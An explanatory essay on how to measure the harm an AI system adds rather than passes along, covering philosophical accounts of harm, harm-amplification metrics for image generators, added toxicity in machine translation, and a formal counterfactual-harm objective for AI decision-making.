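# What an AI system adds to harm and what it passes along

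## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems such as chatbots and image generators produce text and pictures in response to people's requests, and some of what they produce is harmful. Sometimes the harm was already in the request, as when a person asks for an insult and gets one. At other times a person asks for something harmless and gets something nasty. It is natural to say that the system passes harm along in the first case and adds harm of its own in the second. There are several ways to measure how much harm a system adds, and they can give different verdicts on the same case. Engineers who test image generators compare the picture with the prompt, the text that the user typed. Many philosophers compare the victim's life with the life the victim would otherwise have had. Others look at what the system caused, or simply at how bad the victim's condition is.

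Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In the first, the mild request, a user asks an image generator for a picture of a colleague at the beach, and the system returns a degrading picture of that colleague. In the second, the harmful request, the user explicitly asks for the degrading picture and gets exactly the same image. Suppose a classifier, a program trained to rate content, gives every prompt and picture a harm score between 0 and 1. It scores the beach prompt 0.1, the request for the degrading picture 0.8, and the picture itself 0.8 in both cases.

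*Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example of a mild request. The researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a photograph of a model walking along the beach, seen from behind, and the paper prints the result among its examples of sexually explicit output.

One way to measure what the system contributed is to subtract the request's score from the picture's score. This method uses an input baseline, meaning that it measures from the request. By this measure, the system added a good deal of harm in response to the mild request (0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7) and none in response to the harmful one (0.8 − 0.8 = 0). Yet both pictures show the colleague in exactly the same way to anyone in the office who sees them.

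### Content, victim, responsibility

Part of the puzzle comes from running three questions together: how harmful the content is, whether the colleague suffers harm, and who is responsible.

A harm score rates only the content of a picture or sentence, using criteria that somebody has to choose. Hao and colleagues call the notion of unsafe content "highly contextual" because it depends on what the system can do, who uses it and for what, and what society or regulators expect. For their own tests, they chose sexually explicit content and violent content and defined each. Different definitions would change the scores. Once the definitions are set, though, a picture that scores 0.8 gets that score no matter who asked for it or whether anyone looks at it.

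Whether the colleague suffers harm depends on what happens in the colleague's life, so a score can't settle it. Probably nothing happens to the colleague if the user deletes the picture at once, but a lot might if it goes round the office. In *What is Harming?*, the philosopher Molly Gardner divides the problem into the "currency" of harm and its "measure", terms she takes from Victor Tadros. The currency is what harm damages, such as a person's well-being or some narrower set of important interests. The measure is how the damage has to relate to the act. The act might have to leave the person worse off than they were, would have been, or should have been, or it might only have to cause the damage.

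How we measure harm matters a good deal for pictures. Suppose people share the picture for years and the colleague never finds out. Gardner discusses a similar case from Shelly Kagan, in which a businessman dies believing that his family loved him and his peers respected him, when his wife was cheating on him and his peers were pretending. Kagan judges that the man himself was no worse off but that his life was worse. Gardner replies that if his well-being really was unaffected, there is little reason to call this a harm. She leaves open whether a person can suffer a loss of well-being without experiencing it, and whether the colleague was harmed depends on the answer.

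In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) distinguishes being in a harmed state from someone's having brought that state about. She imagines two versions of a story in which Anne breaks her nose. In one version the break depends on something Bert does, and in the other it will happen regardless. Anne has a broken nose in both versions, but Bert may have harmed her in only one. Likewise, if the picture has the same effects after either request, the colleague is equally badly off, and any difference between the cases has to lie in what the user or the system did.

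Responsibility is the easiest of the three to mix into the definition of harm. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg made it part of his definition of harming. As Perry (2003) sets out the analysis in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, A harms B only if A acts, the action is faulty (A intends the bad consequences, or is reckless or negligent about them), A has no excuse or justification, the action adversely affects B's interests, and it violates B's right. Perry objects that fault and the violation of a right may well be necessary for blame or legal liability, but that someone who damages another person's interests without fault has still harmed them. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, agrees and borrows Ben Bradley's example of a falling boulder, which harms the person beneath it in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it.

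Perry and Hanna seem right about this, and their point helps with the two cases. The user who asked for a degrading picture looks much guiltier than the user who wanted a beach photo, but that guilt doesn't affect the colleague. How far it reduces the responsibility of the system's makers is a separate dispute. Feinberg's terms fit an image generator awkwardly. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg says that a person suffers harm in the usual legal sense only when someone invades one of their interests, and that only human beings can invade an interest. An earthquake can cause enormous harm "in the ordinary sense" without invading any interest. An image generator isn't a human being either, though people built it and a person typed the prompt.

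### Baselines

A baseline is the state, action or score that one compares with an output or outcome to decide whether the system added harm. The request is only one possible baseline. The table applies seven such baselines to the two cases.

| Baseline | The mild request | The harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The system added 0.7 | The system added nothing |
| No output, counted as a score of zero | The system added 0.8 | The system added 0.8 |
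| A refusal | Worse, since this user would probably have settled for an ordinary photo | Depends on whether the user gives up, rewords the request or goes elsewhere |
| The user working alone | Worse, since this user had no degrading picture in mind | Depends on the user's skill with a photo editor |
| Another tool | Depends on whether the other tool makes the same mistake | Depends on whether the other tool complies |
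| An earlier state, such as the colleague's life the day before | Worse, if the picture does the colleague any damage | Worse, if the picture does the colleague any damage |
| A fixed standard, such as a maximum score of 0.5 | Over the limit | Over the limit |

The two cases give the same result if the baseline is no output, an earlier state or a fixed standard, because none of these depends on the user. The results can differ if the baseline includes something the user brought, such as a bad intention, some skill or other software. A refusal also differs from no output, even though neither contains a picture, because a user who reads a refusal knows what happened and can try again.

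Baselines for measuring harm can sound alike but give opposite results. Feinberg imagined that someone wrongfully detains a woman, causing her to miss the Miss America pageant, where she would have won the title and a million dollars. She has lost nothing compared with the day before, but she has lost a million dollars compared with what would have happened. Feinberg concluded that harm depends on what would have happened. Perry, who retells the story, prefers the comparison with the earlier state.

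A fixed standard can be set without asking about other times or other possibilities. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a level of well-being called the default utility, and counts an event as harmful when it causes someone to end up below that level. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) instead uses a default action, and compares what happened with what that action would have brought about. Someone has to choose the default in both cases. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a merit. They say that people who disagree about whether a doctor causes harm by ending the life of a patient in great pain are disagreeing about which default is appropriate.

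A definition of harm can also use two baselines at once. Unruh starts from the formula that a person suffers harm if and only if their welfare is below a fixed threshold or below a comparative baseline. In her finished version, the comparative baseline is how well off the person was before. She includes the threshold because someone born with a painful condition has never been better off, and the comparative baseline because a brilliant professor who loses a few IQ points is still doing fine by any fixed threshold.

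Alastair Norcross goes further and denies that any one baseline is the right one. According to Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm*, Norcross thinks we can properly say only that an act turns out worse for a person than one named alternative and better than another. Eggleston disagrees and defends ordinary statements that an act harmed someone, made without naming an alternative.

### What would have happened

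Several of these baselines involve things that never happened, so statements about them are counterfactuals, which have the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". The usual test comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) states it in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. The counterfactual is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. In practice, that means changing as little as possible to make A true and then checking whether C holds.

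To test the claim "if the system had refused, the user would have given up", we keep everything the same until the reply, including the prompt and any grudge the user has against the colleague. We then replace the reply with a refusal and consider what would happen next. We can't reason backwards from the refusal to conclude that the prompt must have been worse. Lewis called this backtracking and excluded it from his test for causes.

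The simplest use of counterfactuals is but-for dependence, where an outcome depends on an event if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Lewis thought such dependence was sufficient for causation but not necessary, because a backup may have been ready to bring about the same outcome. Philosophers call this preemption, as when a second assassin stands by in case the first doesn't fire.

A causal model uses variables linked by equations to represent what depends on what, so that we can calculate counterfactuals. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals gas connected × gas knob, the flame equals gas level × igniter, and how well the meat cooks equals flame × meat on. With the gas connected (1), the knob on high (3), the igniter pressed (1) and the meat on the grill (1), the flame is 3 and the meat comes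 out well done (3). To find out what a low flame would have done, we replace the equation for the flame with flame = 1 and solve again. The meat now comes out rare (1). Replacing an equation in this way is called an intervention. The knob stays on high because the intervention changes the effects of the flame but not its causes.

The harmful request can be modeled with one equation, picture = request × compliance, where each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either the request or compliance is 0, there is no picture, so the picture depends on both the user and the system. The same is true of the mild request, where the picture required both the user's innocent prompt about the beach and the system's mistake. This but-for dependence is easy to find, and it cannot by itself show who is responsible for a picture, or for how much of it.

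The equation also assumes that the user could not get help elsewhere. There may be no fact about what the user would have done after a refusal. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been. A causal model always gives an answer, but only because someone wrote equations that determine one.

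### Four positions and where they come from

On the input baseline, a system adds harm when its output is more harmful than the user's input by more than a set margin. Hao and colleagues call this harm amplification. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred. On the causal account, an event harms someone if and only if it causes a state that is a harm for them. On the non-comparative account, suffering harm means being in a certain kind of bad condition, whatever the alternative was.

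Some of these are compatible. The input baseline is about content, while the other three are about people. Gardner points out that the philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman combine two of them by using the non-comparative account to explain what a harm is and the causal account to explain what it takes to inflict one.

The three positions about people grew out of moral and legal philosophy. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and anyone who accepts that needs to know what harm is. Feinberg took up the question for the criminal and civil law and arrived at his counterfactual test. Derek Parfit also held a counterfactual view, according to Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, but he gave critics of that view one of their best cases. *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit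 1984) starts from the fact that who exists depends on when conception took place. In Parfit's example, a 14-year-old girl has a child now and gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. Had she waited, he would not have been better off, because she would have had a different child and he would never have existed. So on the counterfactual comparative account she did not harm him, which many people find hard to believe. Gardner thinks the causal account handles the case better, since the girl's decision did cause his bad start.

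In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the traditional favourite and the causal account as an increasingly popular alternative. Zhou's 2026 survey, *What Harm Means*, still reports significant disagreement about what counts as harm. By 2012, Bradley was so tired of the counterexamples that he wanted moral philosophers to drop the notion. Beckers and colleagues quote his complaint and reply that the notion has become harder to do without, noting that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act mentions "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. People can act on an informal sense of what harm is, but the autonomous systems Beckers and colleagues have in mind lack that sense, so someone has to write a definition for them.

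## Judging the output against the user's input

The input baseline is the easiest of the four positions to turn into a test. A tester needs only the prompt, the output and some way of scoring both, and doesn't have to work out how the colleague's life would otherwise have gone or whether the picture reached anyone.

A rise in the number of harmful outputs might mean that the system got worse or that more users started asking for harmful things. Judging each output against the user's request helps to separate these two explanations.

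Using the input as the baseline also helps protect people who asked for nothing harmful. Hao and colleagues give the example of a user who types "black gay man" into an image generator and gets a sexualized picture. They think such cases may pose a greater risk than prompts written to provoke bad output, because the user doesn't expect the harm.

Some tools are meant to reproduce their input faithfully. A translator who turns a threat into a polite note has done the job badly, and the person under threat may suffer for it. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a paper on machine translation for 200 languages, holds that a general-purpose system should translate any source text adequately, including toxic language, but should not add toxicity that the source lacks. A ban on toxic output would make a translation tool useless to a court, or to a moderator reading abusive messages in a foreign language.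 Judged against the input, a translator can reproduce an insult without adding harm.

### Harm amplification in image generators

Hao and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let t be the prompt, i the image that the generator makes from it, and H a function that gives each of them a harm score. Harm amplification occurs when

H(i) > H(t) + τ

where τ (tau) is a threshold that somebody sets in advance. Suppose τ is 0.2. The mild request amplifies harm, because 0.8 is more than 0.1 + 0.2. The harmful request does not, because 0.8 is less than 0.8 + 0.2. In fact no picture could amplify that request, since harm scores stop at 1. Hao and colleagues decline to fix a value for τ. They think the people responsible for each product should choose it, with advice from a wider range of stakeholders.

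The harder part is finding a usable H, and they offer three methods for different circumstances.

Setting distribution-based thresholds takes a lot of data. One classifier scores a large set of prompts, and another scores the images that a generator makes from them. The researchers sort the prompts into equal score ranges, or buckets, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4. For each bucket, they find a high percentile of the image scores, such as the 95th. They then fit a straight line through these values, which gives each bucket its threshold. An image amplifies harm if it scores above the threshold for its prompt's bucket. To fit their line, Hao and colleagues took 497,157 prompts from in-house trials of generative models and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate four images for each, nearly two million in total, with no safety filters.

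The bucket flip method needs no such data. Testers sort prompt scores and image scores into the same five buckets and count amplification when the image lands in a higher bucket than the prompt. The mild request falls in the lowest bucket and its picture in the fourth. The method suits companies whose classifiers rate harm only as low, medium or high. But it is crude, because it counts a move from 0.19 to 0.21 as amplification but not a move from 0.01 to 0.19.

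Image-text co-embedding is for researchers who have no safety classifiers at all. It relies on CLIP, a freely available model that turns both text and pictures into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in such a way that a picture and its caption end up close together. The researchers pick 15 words for each kind of harm (for violence these include "blood", "weapons" and "wound"). The harm score of a prompt or picture x is its average closeness to those words:

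H(x) = (1/15) × [cos(h₁, x) + … + cos(h₁₅, x)]

Each h is the embedding of one harm word, and cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The picture amplifies harm if it is more than τ closer to the harm words than the prompt is.

Hao and colleagues tested all three methods on 1,125 pairs of prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest in which people looked for failures in DALL-E 2 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Five or six trained raters judged every prompt and every image separately. An image counted as amplifying harm if a larger share of raters saw sexual (or violent) content in the image than in the prompt. In the table, precision is the share of a method's flags that matched the raters' verdict, and recall is the share of amplifying images that the method flagged.

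| Method | Sexual content: precision | Sexual content: recall | Violence: precision | Violence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-based thresholds | 0.864 | 0.985 | 0.460 | 0.831 |
| Bucket flip | 0.910 | 0.950 | 0.708 | 0.554 |
| Image-text co-embedding | 0.585 | 0.920 | 0.322 | 0.566 |

Both classifier methods do well on sexual content but worse on violence. More than half of the distribution-based method's violence flags were false alarms, and bucket flip missed nearly half of the real cases. Hao and colleagues suspect that the violence classifiers are weaker or the human labels noisier. The co-embedding figures somewhat overstate that method's performance, because the researchers chose the τ that gave the best results on the same 1,125 pairs.

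I would be a little wary of the raters' verdicts too, though for a different reason than noise.

The share of raters who see violence in something measures how much they agree, not how bad the violence is. If all five raters see violence in a prompt about a fistfight, no image can count as amplifying that prompt, even an image of a massacre.

Amplification of sexual content was also significantly more common in pictures where most of the people looked female (p < 0.001). For violence, there was no significant difference by gender (p = 0.492). The input baseline is most useful for findings like the first, because a plain count of sexual pictures of women would not show whether users had asked for them. Comparing the pictures with their prompts largely removes that doubt. However, the contestants were trying to make the generators fail, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

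Hao and colleagues took the prompt "black gay man" and changed one term at a time. Changing the race left the amplification of sexual content about the same, while changing the sexual orientation reduced it a lot. The user typed every word of that prompt, but the sexual content seems to have come from what the model associates with "gay".

### Added toxicity in machine translation

Translation researchers had a similar idea earlier, which they called added toxicity. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) defines it as toxicity in the translation that is absent from the source text. The definition does not cover translations that drop toxicity present in the source.

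Researchers tested a translation model on 472,991 English sentences, built from templates such as "I am a disabled parent" with hundreds of different descriptions of people. The model translated each sentence into 164 languages. A translation counted as toxic if it contained at least one entry from a list of toxic words in that language. The rate of added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% across languages and was below 1% in all but 13 of them. The 5% maximum partly reflects the researchers' decision to drop any language above that rate, on the grounds that its word list was faulty. Added toxicity was more common for sentences about sexual orientation (1.5%) than for those about disability and other aspects of ability (0.4%).

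Native speakers then checked the flagged sentences in several languages. They found almost no false alarms in Spanish or French, but 35.8% of the flags in Western Persian and 59.2% of the few flags in Simplified Chinese were false.

The word list found no toxicity in any of the English sentences, so counting added toxicity in this test was the same as counting all toxicity in the output. The list missed some hostile sentences, such as those built from the template "I hate" followed by a group of people, because they contain no listed word. The test therefore measures how often the model produces vulgar words from sentences that have none. It can't measure how well comparing the output with the input works when the source is toxic, which is where that method and a fixed limit on output would give different results.

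The researchers also looked for causes by estimating how much each word of a translation depends on the source sentence rather than on the words the model has already written. If the source contributes less than 40%, they treat the word as a likely hallucination, meaning the model made it up. One French translation of "I love being chubby" ended in a vulgar word that matched nothing in the English. Other cases were mistranslations, as when "gangly" became a Catalan word for "bastard".

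Low source contribution was a weak signal of what a system adds, although it reflects how the model produced a word and doesn't require anyone to subtract scores. A mistranslated word can depend heavily on the source and still be an insult that the source doesn't contain. Among the words that translated the descriptions of people, 45.6% of the toxic ones had a source contribution above 40%, compared with 54.8% of the others. Combining low contribution with a check for unstable translations flagged 11.0% of all translations but caught only 22.3% of the toxic ones.

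Developers can reduce added toxicity by removing training examples in which only the source or only the translation is toxic, but then they have to retrain the model. Later methods work during translation instead. *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-Jussà, 2024) adjusts the model's internal weights when a toxic word appears and then rescores the candidate translations. It cut added toxicity by 57% across 164 languages and kept 99.5% of the translation quality.

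*Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler method called MinTox. The system translates as usual and checks the result for toxic words. If it finds any and the source has none, it bans those words and translates again. This removed 25% to 95% of added toxicity and worked better for text than for speech. In one example, the first Spanish translation turned "a stocky girl" into a stupid girl, and the second was correct.

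MinTox does not change the translation when the source is toxic. Its designers consider this closer to the spirit of translation, but they acknowledge that it leaves a gap. If the source contains one mild swear word and the translation contains five vicious ones, MinTox leaves the translation as it is.

If a translation is meant to be faithful, removing toxicity is an error too. García Gilabert and colleagues say so, although they think adding toxicity damages users' trust more. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) sets out a method for preserving harmful expressions in translation. By contrast, hardly anyone would complain that an image generator had made a picture less degrading than the user wanted. Translation researchers seem to want to judge output against the input mainly for accuracy, while Hao and colleagues want to do so mainly to protect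 people.

### Newer tests

Recent translation work has moved closer to the formula used for images. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, defines added toxicity as the increase in a classifier's raw score from source to translation, and uses thresholds to decide which increases to flag. Across 207 languages, every system compared had a flagging rate below 1.5%, though the paper warns that its test sentences may be too tame to provoke much added toxicity. Measured toxicity also depends on the detector. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) reports added toxicity of up to 1.7% with one detector and up to 2.3% with another on the same data.

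The term "harm amplification" also has a second meaning. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) uses it for help that lets a malicious user do more than they could alone or with a web search. This baseline is what the user could do without the model, rather than the user's input.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of amplification, and it found none. It compared diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing random noise, with newer multimodal models, which combine image generation with a language model. The multimodal models produced more unsafe images. One possible explanation was amplification, meaning that these models embellish a nasty prompt before drawing it, making it nastier.

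The researchers asked three multimodal models to rephrase a set of detailed unsafe prompts, then scored the results for toxicity. The average score fell from 0.368 for the original prompts to 0.247 when Bagel rephrased them, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus Pro. Because this test compares text with text, it avoids the difficulty of scoring a sentence against a picture.

Asking a model to rephrase a prompt doesn't show directly how it processes that prompt when generating an image, so some hidden amplification remains possible. But the results fit the embellishment theory poorly. Janus Pro wrote the mildest prompts of the three, yet it had the highest rate of unsafe images on the original prompts, at 61.3%. The rates for the two diffusion models were 28.0% and 20.0%.

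Leng and colleagues found better support for another explanation, that the multimodal models understand prompts better. Given 50 complicated unsafe prompts, the diffusion models returned damaged images, such as garbled pixels or scraps of text, 80.0% and 66.0% of the time. No multimodal model did so more than 4.5% of the time. The safety classifier labeled 99.4% of the damaged images as safe. A generator can therefore get a low harm score by failing to draw the picture, and subtracting the prompt's score doesn't correct this.

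### Comparing like with like

Subtracting a prompt's score from a picture's score makes sense only if both scores are on the same scale. Two different classifiers usually produce them, so 0.8 from one may not mean the same as 0.8 from the other. If the text classifier were slightly harsher and gave the harmful request 0.95, the same picture, still scored 0.8, would appear to reduce harm by 0.15.

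Hao and colleagues know about this problem. They recommend bucket flip only when the two classifiers are well aligned, and they designed the distribution-based method to avoid comparing text scores directly with image scores.

But that method has its own weakness. Roughly 5% of the images in each bucket will score above the 95th percentile, however good or bad the generator is. If a generator were so bad that most innocent beach prompts produced degrading pictures with scores around 0.8, the threshold for mild prompts would be at least that high, and the picture of the colleague would pass as normal.

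Testers can avoid this problem by setting the thresholds with one generator and applying them to others. Hao and colleagues did this in part. They set their threshold using Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the contest images came from several generators. But a flag then means that a picture is unusually harmful compared with what Stable Diffusion 2.1 produces for prompts with similar scores. This is useful for comparing products, but it no longer compares a picture with its own prompt.

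Apparent amplification can also come from a poor match between the things compared. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studies bias amplification, in which a model exaggerates an imbalance in its training data. Hao and colleagues distinguish this from amplification measured against the prompt, but a poor match can create the appearance of either.

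For each occupation, the measure is how much further the percentage of women is from 50 in the generated pictures than in the training pictures. If 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women, but only 10% of those in the generated pictures, the model has amplified the bias by 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. Across 62 occupations, Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 points on average.

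Most of this reflected how people write captions, which often mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, so the fairer comparison was with training images whose captions didn't mention it either. Only 10% of the engineers in those images were female, the same share as in the generated pictures.

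Average bias amplification across all occupations fell to 8.66 points when the researchers left out captions that mentioned gender, and to 4.35 when they also picked captions worded like the prompts. It fell to 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. That was still significantly different from zero, so the model did amplify bias slightly. Seshadri and colleagues add that preserving a bias without amplifying it may also be undesirable, and the same concern applies when a system passes harm along.

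In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on sets of pictures with different shares of unsafe ones. When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 20.6% of the outputs were too, which they describe as a 17-fold amplification. But nine in ten of their test prompts were adversarial. On the safe prompts, only 0.9% of outputs were unsafe, which is less than the share in the training data. When no training pictures were flagged as unsafe, 16.6% of outputs were still unsafe, so the rate of unsafe outputs can't simply be a multiple of the rate in the training data.

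A prompt can also fail to match what the user means. A request for a picture of a colleague at the beach doesn't specify the clothes, pose or expression, so the generator has to supply them. A user who knows the right slang can ask for something nasty in words that a classifier scores as mild. The resulting picture might be exactly what that user wanted, but it would still count as amplification.

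### When the request is already harmful

Better scores wouldn't solve the problem of the harmful request. Suppose the two scales match perfectly, and the prompt and the picture both deserve 0.8. Subtracting one score from the other then implies that the system added nothing. But before the system answered, there was only a sentence describing a degrading picture of the colleague, and no picture. The prompt is scored for what it describes, and describing a picture to a machine doesn't yet harm anyone, so subtracting that score treats the harm as if it had already happened.

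Translation differs in this respect because the insult in a source text already exists and can offend anyone who reads the original. This may be why the input baseline seems so natural there. But a translation brings the insult to people who couldn't read it before, so even a faithful translator can affect how much harm the insult does.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *FVH-Bench* that image generators can produce a lot of harmful material by following their prompts faithfully. They gave 11 generators 669 harmful requests for content such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. On average, the generators refused only 2.45%. Three AI models then scored how closely each picture followed its prompt and how fully it realized the harm the prompt called for. Their scores agreed well with human raters' scores. Across the generators, the two measures had a correlation of 0.96.

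The correlation is less surprising than it looks, because when every request is harmful, following the request and realizing the harm are nearly the same thing. This is also a problem for the input baseline, since the best generators in this test produced the most harmful pictures, yet a perfectly faithful one would count as adding nothing. In a separate comparison of 100 pairs, human raters found that the pictures supported the harmful purpose better than text versions did. Turning words into a picture may therefore add to the harm even when the content stays the same.

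The training experiment by Friedrich and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With safe prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe no matter how many unsafe pictures the training data contained, which the researchers attributed to classifier noise. With unsafe prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% when the training data contained no flagged pictures to 29.2% when 9.6% of it was unsafe. The developers' choice of data caused that rise, but a tester who counted only unsafe outputs from safe prompts would have missed it.

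A difference score also tends to shrink as requests get worse. *Probing AI Safety with Source Code* (2025) found that language models added a lot of toxicity to mild inputs and none once the input's toxicity reached about 0.8, although the outputs remained highly toxic. A system whose every output scored 0.8 would produce the same pattern, so the smaller difference doesn't show that the models were more restrained with very toxic requests.

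Defenders of the input baseline can reply that it was meant only to supplement an absolute standard, such as a limit on how harmful any output may be. This is mostly right for image generators. Hao and colleagues offer their definition for use "after harms and safety requirements have been established", and they define unsafe content by what appears in the picture. They also call tests with adversarial prompts valuable, and present their own work as covering what those tests overlook. But they do not say that a picture that breaks the safety requirements counts against the system even when the user asked for it, and they give no rule for combining the two standards.

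The reply doesn't work for translation. Costa-jussà and colleagues write that they aim to keep translations faithful to their inputs. They recognize that someone could use their word lists to suppress toxicity in general, but say this is not their aim. They judge the output against the input instead of an absolute standard.

The input baseline is still useful alongside a fixed limit. Both pictures of the colleague fail a limit of 0.5, and the amplification score helps the developers find out why. After the mild request, they should look at what the model has learned to associate with beaches, and after the harmful one, at which requests it accepts. The baseline can also catch pictures that a limit would let through. If the beach prompt had produced a slightly suggestive picture with a score of 0.4, it would have passed the limit despite scoring 0.3 higher than the request.

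## Judging the outcome against what would otherwise have happened

On the counterfactual comparative account, whether the degrading picture harmed the colleague depends on whether they would have been better off without it. Hanna specifies that the account is about overall harm, since one event can have both good and bad effects. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, gives the example of saving someone's life but breaking their leg in the process. The broken leg is a harm in one respect (a *pro tanto* harm), but overall you have benefited them.

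Even the account's critics admit its attractions. Carlson calls it simple and elegant. Benefit is harm with the comparison reversed, so one definition covers both. The account also measures the size of a harm, as the gap between how well off the person is and how well off they would have been. It doesn't depend on any particular theory of what makes a life go well, so people who think that only experiences matter and people who think that reputation matters too can both use it. It also explains how death can harm someone who no longer feels anything, since a fatal accident can deprive a person of good years. Ben Bradley summarized the account's virtues in 2012 before rejecting it, and Hanna, who defends it, still recommends the summary.

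*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) answers five objections to the account, partly by arguing that the right comparison depends on context, as it does for counterfactuals generally. Neil Feit's book *Bad Things* also defends the account at length, according to the University at Buffalo's *Oxford University Press to publish book by Neil Feit*.

*Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that the account fits badly with the moral importance people usually attach to harm, and that Feit's answer to this complaint fails. Hanna replies that the account defines which events are harmful and leaves open how strong our reasons are to avoid them. We may need theories of rights and desert to work that out. This seems fair enough, since a definition can identify harms without measuring those reasons.

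Carlson has a more awkward objection. Suppose you can throw a dart at either of two boards. You win $1,000 for hitting board A, $1,200 for hitting the thin ring around it, and $100 for hitting board B. If you hit board A, you would otherwise have hit the ring, so hitting board A counts as harming you. If you hit board B, you would otherwise have missed everything, so hitting board B counts as benefiting you. Yet you have no reason to prefer board B.

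The problem comes from comparing each throw with a different alternative. If we compare both with not throwing, board A benefits you by $1,000 and board B by $100, as one would expect. Carlson tentatively argues that specifying the alternative doesn't help much in general, but it does resolve this case, and the formal version of the account relies on it.

### A formula for harm

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues turned the account into a formula that an AI system could use in making decisions. It needs a causal model, a utility function U that gives the person's well-being, and a default action, written ā. If someone takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

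h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

Here y* is an outcome the default action might have produced, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability that it would have done so, given what actually happened. The "max" sets the harm to zero whenever the default would have been no better. The sum runs over every possible y*. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

Richens and colleagues illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A safe treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. So 80% of patients recover with either treatment. The table shows what happens to 100 patients, assuming that the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered untreated and those who would not.

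| Without treatment | With treatment | Safe treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have died | Recover | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died | Die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have recovered | Recover | 50 | 40 |
| Would have recovered | Die | 0 | 10 |

Recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment. A patient who dies after the safe treatment would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. A patient who dies after the risky treatment had an even chance of surviving without it, so the harm is 0.5. The risky treatment kills one in five patients, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.3 for the safe treatment and 0.4 for the risky one.

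In both cases, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is also the gap between the 80% recovery rate and the 50% rate without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[benefit] − E[harm]

An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore doesn't care whether it gets its 0.3 by saving 30 people or by saving 40 and killing 10. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors do care, and they systematically favor the safe treatment. To build in this preference, the paper introduces a harm-penalized utility,

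V = U − λh

where λ (lambda) sets how averse the agent is to causing harm. If λ is 1, the safe treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. An agent with this objective trades harm for benefit at a rate of 1 to 1 + λ, so here it wants at least two units of extra benefit for each unit of extra harm.

### Harm and risk

Aversion to harm is different from ordinary caution. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. It can multiply her stake by any number from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever she would have got, or cancel the investment and return her $80.

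A risk-averse assistant maximizes the expected return minus some multiple of its variance. Suppose the multiple is 0.004. The clever trade has a variance of 10,000, so it scores 110 − 40 = 70. Canceling scores 80, because a certain $80 has no variance. The assistant therefore cancels, even though the trade would have left Alice $10 richer however the market moved. No multiple would make it choose the trade. Its objective penalizes the trade for market swings that Alice had already accepted.

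The harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. Leaving it alone therefore causes zero harm, and the assistant never cancels the trade. Multiplying the stake by 20 has an expected return of $2,000 and an expected harm of only about $158, so the assistant takes this gamble whenever its harm aversion, λ, is below roughly 12. A modestly harm-averse assistant can therefore expose Alice to a very large loss. If she would have lost $100 on the original investment, she loses $2,000 instead.

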